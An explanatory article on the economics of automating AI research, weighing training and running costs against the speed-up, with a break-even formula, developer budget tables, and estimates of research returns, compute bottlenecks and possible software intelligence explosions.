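# Would AI that automates AI research pay for itself? Capability, cost and speed

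## What it means for automated AI research to pay for itself

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of the researchers and engineers who build AI systems. This has spread quickly at the companies that train the most capable models. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Agents now do much of this work. These are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as code and experiments. By November 2026, the research organization at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

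A company pays once to train the model behind such agents (the training cost) and then keeps paying to run it (the running cost). The running cost grows with the amount of work the agents do. The system pays for itself if what the company gains from faster AI progress covers both costs. A given level of capability gets cheaper to train every year, so a company that waits pays less, but it goes without the faster research in the meantime.

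### From idea to model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and building one starts with research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. Designing experiments is largely writing and debugging code and putting datasets together. Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but someone running a large one has to spread it across many machines and watch for signs of failure.

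Experiments need a lot of computing power, or compute. Researchers test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and do rehearsals, known as derisking runs, before the final training run that produces the model the company releases. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that this final run can take three months or more. The company then runs copies of the model, some for paying customers and some for its own research.

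AI developers spend money on staff, experiment compute, the final training run, running agents for research, and serving customers. The final run gets most of the attention but takes a small part of the compute budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and only 9.6% of that on the final runs behind its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings gave the spending totals. These estimates have wide error bars. They are also shares of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

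Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, has broken down the full budgets of three developers. Its breakdown for Anthropic relies on press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, so it is the least reliable of the three.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
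| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and everything else | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

Budgets have grown a great deal since then: OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, by Epoch AI's count.

There is no row for running research agents, presumably because that expense is included in R&D compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues looked for data on its size for *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and found almost none. They do cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but this doesn't tell us how large the share is. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will spend only 5–10% of its compute on running its AI researchers, compared with 35% on their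 experiments and 20% on generating training data. If that is roughly right, running the agents costs much less than running their experiments.

### Assistance, parity and full automation

An agent can be useful to a researcher long before it can replace one. Pistillo and colleagues describe a six-level scale from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Anthropic places more than 90% of its AI R&D work at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction, while people still make the decisions and combine the results. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. No part that the company measured was fully autonomous. Nearly all of Claude's contribution still counts as assistance, though some of that assistance is very strong.

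Parity is a stricter standard that includes cost. Cunningham and colleagues use "R&D automatability" to mean that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. Suppose a human team spends $1 million finding a way to reduce the compute that training needs. An agent that finds an equally good improvement for $1 million has reached parity. If the agent spends $10 million, it has the skill, but the work isn't yet automatable under this definition. People often leave out the cost condition when they argue about whether AI "can do" AI research.

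Agents can reach parity before anyone automates research with them, because companies may be slow to change how they work or regulation may keep people in their jobs. Full automation, which means that no human researcher is needed, can also happen without parity, since a company in a hurry might hand all its research to agents that cost more than the people they replace.

Fully automating AI research doesn't determine how fast progress goes, either. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set off an intelligence explosion. This doesn't follow in the models of Cunningham and colleagues, because good ideas may get harder to find, or a scarce input may limit progress. They use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" only for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. Forethought's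 *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) similarly distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI takes over from people, from any acceleration after that. A system can pay for itself without such acceleration, because a large one-time jump in the pace of research is enough if the system's cost is low.

### Algorithmic efficiency and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a model with the same capability took 1,000 units of compute to train last year and takes 500 today, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

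According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates they collect of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.5-fold, for the main training stage at small scale, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. Their own calculation uses threefold. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $33 million a year from now, even if chips got no cheaper. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so companies have mostly used the efficiency gains to build better models rather than to spend less.

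Elasticity is the percentage by which a result rises when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays fixed. If a laboratory adds 10% to its research labor, changes nothing else, and its algorithms improve about 4% faster, the elasticity is 0.4. If it stays at 0.4, doubling the labor makes research 1.32 times as fast (2 to the power 0.4), and ten times the labor makes it only 2.5 times as fast, so an enormous workforce of agents could produce a fairly modest speed-up.

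Elasticities can be estimated from spending shares. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under constant returns to scale, a company that buys its research inputs at the lowest cost will spend on each one in proportion to its elasticity. An input that takes 30% of the research budget, for example, has an elasticity of 0.3. We could therefore learn a lot about the value of adding agents from the share of spending that goes on running them, but that share is not public.

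### What counts as getting the money back

One way for automated research to pay for itself is to produce the same progress for less money, with agents taking over paid work and cutting the wage bill by more than they cost to run. The saving can't exceed the wage bill. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, of which $72 million went to staff, so replacing every employee with agents that cost nothing to run would have saved 23%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing frontier models. Saving that much would be good for any company, but it isn't the reason companies build frontier laboratories.

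A company can also get the same progress sooner. The speed-up is the pace of AI progress with automation divided by the pace without it, so at a speed-up of 2, advances that would have taken a year take six months. This can be worthwhile even if each advance costs more, as long as getting it early is valuable enough.

Automated AI research can also pay for itself through revenue. Better models sell for more, or to more people, and the income buys more chips and data for the next round. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within single companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing as a business plan built around AI that improves itself, coupled with a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI. On that reading, part of the return is revenue that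 the company avoids losing, which doesn't show up as growth.

The value of faster progress overlaps heavily with the revenue from better models. If a better model arrives six months early and earns money for those six months, adding "the value of time" to that revenue counts the same gain twice. Whoever paid for the research doesn't get the whole gain, because a good deal of it goes to users. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which the value that people place on chatbots, beyond what they pay, substantially exceeds the developers' revenues.

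Measuring the cost is difficult too, because the model that does the research is usually also a product. If the company would have trained the same model for its customers anyway, the value of the research has to cover almost nothing beyond the cost of running it. It has to cover the full cost of training as well if the company built the model only for internal use. Most cases lie somewhere between, and any method of splitting the training cost, such as by share of compute used, is a convention.

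The result also depends on what is included in the training cost before it is split. By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which around $500 million went to final training runs. Two people who accept these figures can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about what the models cost, depending on whether they count only the final runs or also all the experiments behind them.

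### A break-even formula

A simple formula ties these quantities together. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let F be the part of the training cost charged to research use, c the yearly cost of running the agents, V the value of a year's progress at the old pace, and s the speed-up. Then

payback time in years = F / ((s − 1)V − c)

At speed-up s, the company makes progress worth sV in one year. It would have made progress worth V without the agents, so automation adds (s − 1)V. Subtracting the running cost c leaves (s − 1)V − c each year to pay off F. If (s − 1)V is no larger than c, nothing is left, and the system never pays for itself.

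Suppose training costs F = $2 billion, running the agents costs c = $1 billion a year, and a year of research progress without automation is worth V = $5 billion. At a speed-up of s = 1.3, automation adds $1.5 billion of progress a year. Subtracting the running cost leaves $0.5 billion, which takes four years to cover the training cost. At a speed-up of 2, the yearly surplus is $4 billion and payback takes six months. At 1.2, the surplus is zero and the training cost is never recovered. Payback time is very sensitive to s just above 1.2, and s is hard to measure.

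Doubling F doubles the payback time, which can lead to a loss if, for example, the payback time is four years and a newer model replaces this one after a year. Doubling c can be worse, because the agents may then never recover F. At a speed-up of 1.3, agents that cost $2 billion a year to run lose money every year, however little they cost to train.

Spending more on agents should also raise s, by an amount that depends on the elasticity. Suppose the company starts at a speed-up of 1.3 and doubles the number of agents, so that c goes from $1 billion to $2 billion. With an elasticity of 0.4, the speed-up rises to about 1.72 and payback shortens from four years to about fifteen months. With an elasticity of 0.1, the speed-up rises only to 1.39, and the investment never pays back.

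With the same numbers, waiting a year can be better than training now. If algorithmic efficiency triples in that year, a training cost of $2 billion falls to about $0.67 billion, a saving of $1.33 billion. Waiting is better at a speed-up of 1.3, where the company gives up only $0.5 billion of surplus, but at a speed-up of 2 it would give up $4 billion and should train the system now. The two options break even at a speed-up of about 1.47.

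The formula is crude because it assumes s and V are constant, ignores interest, and leaves out saved salaries, which one could subtract from c. V is the least certain number because it depends on what rivals do and on whose gains count.

The main views about the return differ largely over s and c. One view is that automated research pays for itself quickly because s becomes so large that the costs hardly matter. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who consider an explosion of progress possible but not certain, estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A second view is that s stays modest however many agents a company runs, because testing ideas still takes compute and training runs still take months. A third view is that c starts so high for the first capable systems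 that companies can afford to run only a few of them, and most of the payoff comes only after running costs fall.

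## The case that automation repays its cost quickly

Those who expect a quick return argue that automation would speed up research. If AI systems can do everything an AI researcher does, a developer can run so many copies that progress jumps at once, and each improvement the copies find gives the developer more or better researchers to look for the next. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known version of this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce "dramatically more advanced AI systems within months, even with fixed computing power". They call this a software intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating through better algorithms, data and training methods, with no new chips.

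Chan, Winter and colleagues are more cautious, calling the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Davidson and Eth are among their co-authors, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common.

Both papers are warnings to policymakers, not investment cases, and neither compares the gains with the cost of training the system. Their arguments imply a quick payback only if the speed-up is about as large as they suggest is possible, and if faster progress is worth a lot of money to whoever paid for the system.

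I. J. Good's 1965 argument had no numbers. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supplied some in 1985 (recounted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). He imagined AI taking over the work of making chips faster. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the AI researchers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year and the third six months. The speed would be infinite after four years, which is a sign that the model leaves something out. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth equation that allows for ideas getting harder to find, and most current work starts from it. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model covered chip research, spending on chips and partial automation. Later work at Forethought concentrates on software, because a developer can use a better algorithm in its own research almost immediately, while better chips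 take years to design and manufacture.

### The size of the workforce

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run many copies afterwards. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in 90 days. Processing a token in training takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one, so after training the same chips could write about 45 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 5.8 million a second. A copy that writes ten words a second needs around 13 tokens a second, so the chips could run about 440,000 copies at that speed. Forethought similarly estimated "probably hundreds of thousands" for the frontier systems of early 2025, and Eth and Davidson expected many millions within a few years as training runs grew.

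Chan and colleagues instead start from a developer's capacity to run models. They estimate that OpenAI alone could generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. To estimate how many tokens a day of research takes, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing daily capacity by that average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

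If an AI can do a day of research by writing 500,000 tokens, that day would cost $5 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens written. Agents also read a great deal, which costs extra, but even twenty times as much, $100, is far below a researcher's daily pay.

All of this depends on the assumption, which Chan and colleagues state openly, that a system as good as a top expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. The benchmark doesn't establish this, because it only measures how many tokens models used in eight hours. On tasks of this kind, people still tended to do better than models when both had more time, so a model that matched an expert for a whole day might have to write many more tokens and cost more to run.

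Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. A thousandfold penalty would shrink the estimate of 20 million researchers to 20,000. That estimate also assumes that OpenAI uses all its running capacity for research and serves no customers. If OpenAI used 5% of that capacity for research, the workforce would be 1 million without the penalty and 1,000 with it. The case therefore depends on running costs being low at the start or falling quickly, and Eth and Davidson expect them to fall quickly.

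### What a 1% gain saves

Finding a way to make training 1% cheaper costs about the same whatever the developer's training budget, but the saving grows with the budget. So as developers spend more on compute, it becomes worth spending more on research into using it efficiently.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early case, an agent that proposes programs, tests them automatically, and builds on the best ones in the next round. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which made an important routine in Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Optimizing a routine like this used to take experts weeks, but with AlphaEvolve it took days of automated experiments. The agent also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. In 2026 Google's Pushmeet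 Kohli wrote that AlphaEvolve was still making the company's infrastructure more efficient.

Google didn't report what the search cost. The table applies a 1% saving to compute budgets estimated by Epoch AI and by Denain and Wu.

| Compute budget | Size | 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, R&D compute, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $1.8 million |
| OpenAI, final training runs, 2024 | about $500 million | $5 million |
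| Anthropic, R&D compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $41 million |
| OpenAI, R&D compute, 2024 | about $5 billion | $50 million |
| OpenAI, all compute committed for 2026 | about $50 billion | $500 million |

If such a search cost $2 million, Z.ai wouldn't quite earn it back in six months, while OpenAI would get back 250 times that amount in 2026. The OpenAI figure overstates the return from a gain like AlphaEvolve's, because faster training doesn't reduce the compute used to serve customers. Even so, a large developer could spend much more than necessary on small improvements and still profit.

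A gain of this size does little for the pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, it already rises by 1% about every three days. To double the pace, agents would have to find about 110 gains like the Gemini one every year, on top of what people find. AlphaEvolve probably paid for itself by saving money, but a developer would need a steady stream of such gains to get the much larger returns that come from speed.

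### Diminishing returns and the feedback loop

Improvements could dwindle, because researchers find the easy ones first. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as fields where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Automated research could offset this, because its discoveries enlarge its own workforce. If a new algorithm halves the compute that each copy needs, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that, with full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

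Forethought uses a toy model to show how a growing AI workforce and increasingly difficult research affect the pace of progress. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. The workforce keeps growing, but progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last.

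Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers can write them in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half with each doubling, each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The tipping point between progress speeding up and slowing down comes when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

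Taken literally, the second version reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time for each round of the loop shrinks towards zero. If every round takes some minimum time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. This matters more for the theory of explosions than for payback, because a developer can recover its costs without infinite efficiency.

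The general version uses Jones's equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a larger β means steeper diminishing returns.

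Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) E^λ. Under full automation the researchers are copies of the AI, so labor rises in proportion to software quality, and we can write E = kA for some constant k. The growth rate is then k^λ A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. Progress accelerates in that case and fades if r is below 1.

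We can estimate r before anyone automates AI research. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, then A^(−β) E^λ must have stayed constant. So β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E, and r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labor. For example, if software efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the research workforce, r is 1.4.

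### Estimates of r and the 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% probability intervals are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. Estimates that Forethought collects for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, so r seems to vary a lot with the subject.

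To see what such values imply, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double through software alone. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is

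4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues say this holds only if r stays at this level and no other bottleneck appears.

Even if r is right, the result is fragile because it depends heavily on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for λ, and the usual reason for including it in the equation is that people duplicate work. Progress accelerates if λ − β is positive, and the size of the difference determines how quickly. If we keep r at about 1.39 and set λ to 1, the tenfold increase takes 23 months. With λ at 0.6, a value Forethought has used, it takes about three years and requires software that is a million times better.

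On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it also leaves out any immediate speedup from replacing a few thousand people with millions of expert-level systems. In this model, an initial jump in pace shortens the whole timetable in proportion, so an eightfold jump on the first day would cut the 17 months to about two.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates the initial jump and the later acceleration together. The simulation begins when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. Compute stays fixed from then on. The results depend most on the size of the initial jump, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches a hard limit.

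For the initial jump, the simulation draws values between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. The evidence for these values is mostly opinion. Five AI researchers estimated that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. When they estimated the sources of the gain separately, the average was 14. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so those averages imply that software progress would be 10 or 28 times as fast. A simple economic formula gives 15. The median of 8 is deliberately cautious.

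For r, Forethought starts from a value of 1.4 measured in image recognition. It doubles this to 2.8 because better training produces more capable researchers as well as more of them, then raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training stage. It then lowers the value to 3 because the compute for experiments has stopped growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get ever-larger machines to invent new algorithms for, and to 1.2 because software will be closer to its limits by 2030. The upward adjustments nearly triple the measured value, and the downward ones bring it to slightly below where it started. Each adjustment is a judgment call, and changing one or two could easily put the result on either side of 1. The simulation draws values from 0.4 to 3.6, which seems a fair reflection of this uncertainty.

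The distance to the limit is the most speculative part. Forethought puts it at 6 to 16 factors of ten, based partly on how much more efficiently people learn than AI does and how far human learning is from the best possible. As software approaches the limit, r falls to zero, so every explosion in the simulation eventually stops.

In about 60% of the runs, AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it makes at least ten. For progress within four months, the figures are 40% and 10%. "Three years of progress" means three years at the recent overall rate, which includes gains from growing compute, so software has to advance six years' worth to make up for the missing compute. The results are much the same if AI gradually speeds up research before full automation. The simulation's makers have little confidence in the exact numbers, but they think a year of progress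 more than three times as fast as today's could easily happen.

Under favorable assumptions, a speed-up of 3 would be more than enough to repay the training cost quickly. With the invented numbers from the earlier break-even example, the yearly surplus would be $9 billion, and the developer would recover the $2 billion training cost in under three months. If the training cost were ten times as high, recovering it would take a little over two years, and newer models might well have replaced the system by then.

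### Testing the estimates of r

The explosion is supposed to happen on fixed hardware, but every measurement of r comes from years in which compute grew enormously, which makes it hard to tell what the researchers contributed. Some algorithms are much more useful at large scale. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small training scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. A company that only bought more chips would have recorded a rising efficiency gain from the same invention. The usual estimates attribute that gain to researchers, which makes r too high.

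In the same article, Ho also gives a reason why estimates of r might be too low. They usually assume that software efficiency triples each year, but Ho's best guess has risen to about tenfold a year. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, that change alone would roughly double it. Ho still doesn't expect an explosion, but allows that the bottlenecks may not be strong enough to prevent one.

Forethought moved from 3 to 1.7 to try to correct for this effect. The correction rests on a single comparison in image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of capability instead of every nine, and there is no particular reason why language models should need the same correction. Chan and colleagues accept that growing compute biases r upward, but they make the good point that most estimates also ignore gains made after the main training stage. They also suggest that AI researchers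 might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, which is speculative. Evidence is divided on whether experiment compute is a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gets divergent results from two versions of its model, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is devoted to the objection.

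Research labor is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people who published papers in a field. For language models, this leaves out people in neighboring fields whose ideas proved useful. For example, the residual connection, a standard component of the transformer, came from computer vision. But counting neighboring fields brings in many people who contributed nothing. Only the growth rate of the head count affects r, so a wrong count matters only if the number of people left out grew faster or more slowly than the number counted, and nobody knows which it was.

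The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the compute needed to run the model. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether the two give the same r. To convert better training into more labor, they have to assume that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

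*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tries to repair this, and is the best check so far on two of the weak points. Its main input is how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen, judging by the prices of openly available models. Because the price data cover few models and a short period, Tadepalli combines them with three estimates of training efficiency. Together they imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. For labor, Tadepalli replaces author counts with staff numbers at AI companies, which grew by 0.86 a year on the same scale. The ratio gives an r of 1.07, almost exactly on the dividing line, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The price data alone would give about 1.36.

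Tadepalli also objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer science students can do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore requires both that AI become cheaper to run quickly enough and that it take over new kinds of research task quickly enough. The second requirement looks easier to meet, with a central estimate of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Both are met in 49% of simulated cases, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

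Those who expect an explosion can also use the point about Radford. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, then making AI smarter is worth more than the simple equation implies, and the true r is higher. Forethought follows this reasoning when it doubles r to account for greater capability, but the evidence for the size of that adjustment comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The rate of efficiency progress is a larger source of uncertainty. Tadepalli calculates that knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

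### Payback when progress fizzles

Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, judge that AI has not yet made research productive enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Automation could repay its cost quickly even if they never reach that point. Forethought works through an example in which r is only 0.7 and software takes one month to double when full automation begins. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Despite this slowdown, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

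At today's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, software would double 2.7 times in a year. In Forethought's example, it doubles about 5.5 times in the first year, or roughly twice as fast. With the same invented numbers, that speed-up is enough to repay the cost in six months.

The result is very different if the initial jump is small. Suppose r is again 0.7 but full automation only doubles the pace of software progress, the bottom of Forethought's range. The first doubling takes two and a quarter months, but by the fourth the pace has dropped below today's. The speed-up over the whole first year is about 1.3. At that rate the developer would need four years to recover the training cost, but progress slows too much in that time for this to happen. The size of the initial jump matters at least as much for payback as r does, and the evidence on the jump is thinner, largely the expectations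 of a handful of researchers.

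## The case that experiments and training time limit the return

Abundant AI labor may speed up AI research much less than the amount of labor suggests, because researchers can seldom tell whether an idea works without running an experiment, and experiments need chips. Once agents can write experiments faster than the chips can run them, adding agents only lengthens the queue of experiments waiting to run. Each advance also tends to take more experiments than the last. So with a fixed stock of chips, progress should slow again after the agents have made experiments as efficient as they can.

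Agents run on chips that a company may have to take from its experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* therefore concludes that a company should run no copies of an agent whose ideas are only as good as those of the best human, because people can already supply more ideas than the chips can test. On this view, automation has little effect on research until AI is better than the best people at predicting which experiments will work. This seems too strong, because it leaves out wages. If an agent does a researcher's job for less than the researcher's pay, the company can spend the difference on more chips, as long as there are chips to buy.

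### How far labor can replace compute

The disagreement is about how easily labor can stand in for experiment compute. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labor (human or AI), and γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a given amount of compute limits output no matter how much labor is added. At σ = 0, labor and compute are needed in fixed proportions, so extra labor is useless without extra compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

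The table shows the pace of software progress when labor grows a hundredfold, with γ set to one half and the original pace set to 1. The third column covers the case where the company takes the chips for its agents from its experiments, which lose a fifth of their compute.

| σ | 100 times the labor | 100 times the labor, a fifth less experiment compute | Unlimited labor, original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
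| 2.58 | 35 | 35 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 10 | 8.9 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The advice to run zero copies is right in the bottom row, because agents that take a fifth of the chips slow research by a fifth, but losing those chips hardly matters in the top row.

Automation can pay for itself even when σ is fairly low. At σ = 0.5, software progress doubles. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growing compute for the rest, AI progress overall becomes about 1.5 times as fast. With the invented numbers from the break-even example, the company would recover its money in about 16 months.

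An explosion is much harder to get. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion depends only on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by labor's share, 1 − γ, must be above 1. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds, so the product is about a third of r, which brings all their central estimates below 1. If σ is below 1, progress can explode only if better algorithms make further improvements easier to find. But then a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

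### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. A company minimizing its research costs will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. This response is stronger when compute replaces labor more easily. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

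With research compute as the input, they found σ = 2.58, so when labor becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. When they instead used the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute, they found σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that labor can hardly replace such experiments.

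The results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As compute got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as we would expect if compute could easily replace labor. But training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as we would expect if labor could not easily replace them.

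The second estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so a close fit is weak evidence. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

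The first estimate isn't much more reliable, because it uses the same assumed ratio and many of the wages are imputed from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it does, completely. With only four companies and these data, any value of σ in the table remains possible.

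### Whether experiments have to be large

The choice between the two versions depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a better algorithm lets a company run both its agents and its experiments on half the chips. The company can then double both inputs, which doubles research output whatever σ is, so compute no longer prevents an explosion. This works only if experiments can stay at the same level of capability. If they have to keep up with the company's latest models, the company uses the efficiency gain to make each experiment more advanced and can't run any more of them than before.

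*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that scale matters. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer.

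But as in Ho's example, the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that switching to an early form of the transformer was worth a factor of 352, and that better balancing model size and training data was worth another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they can explain, on a logarithmic scale.

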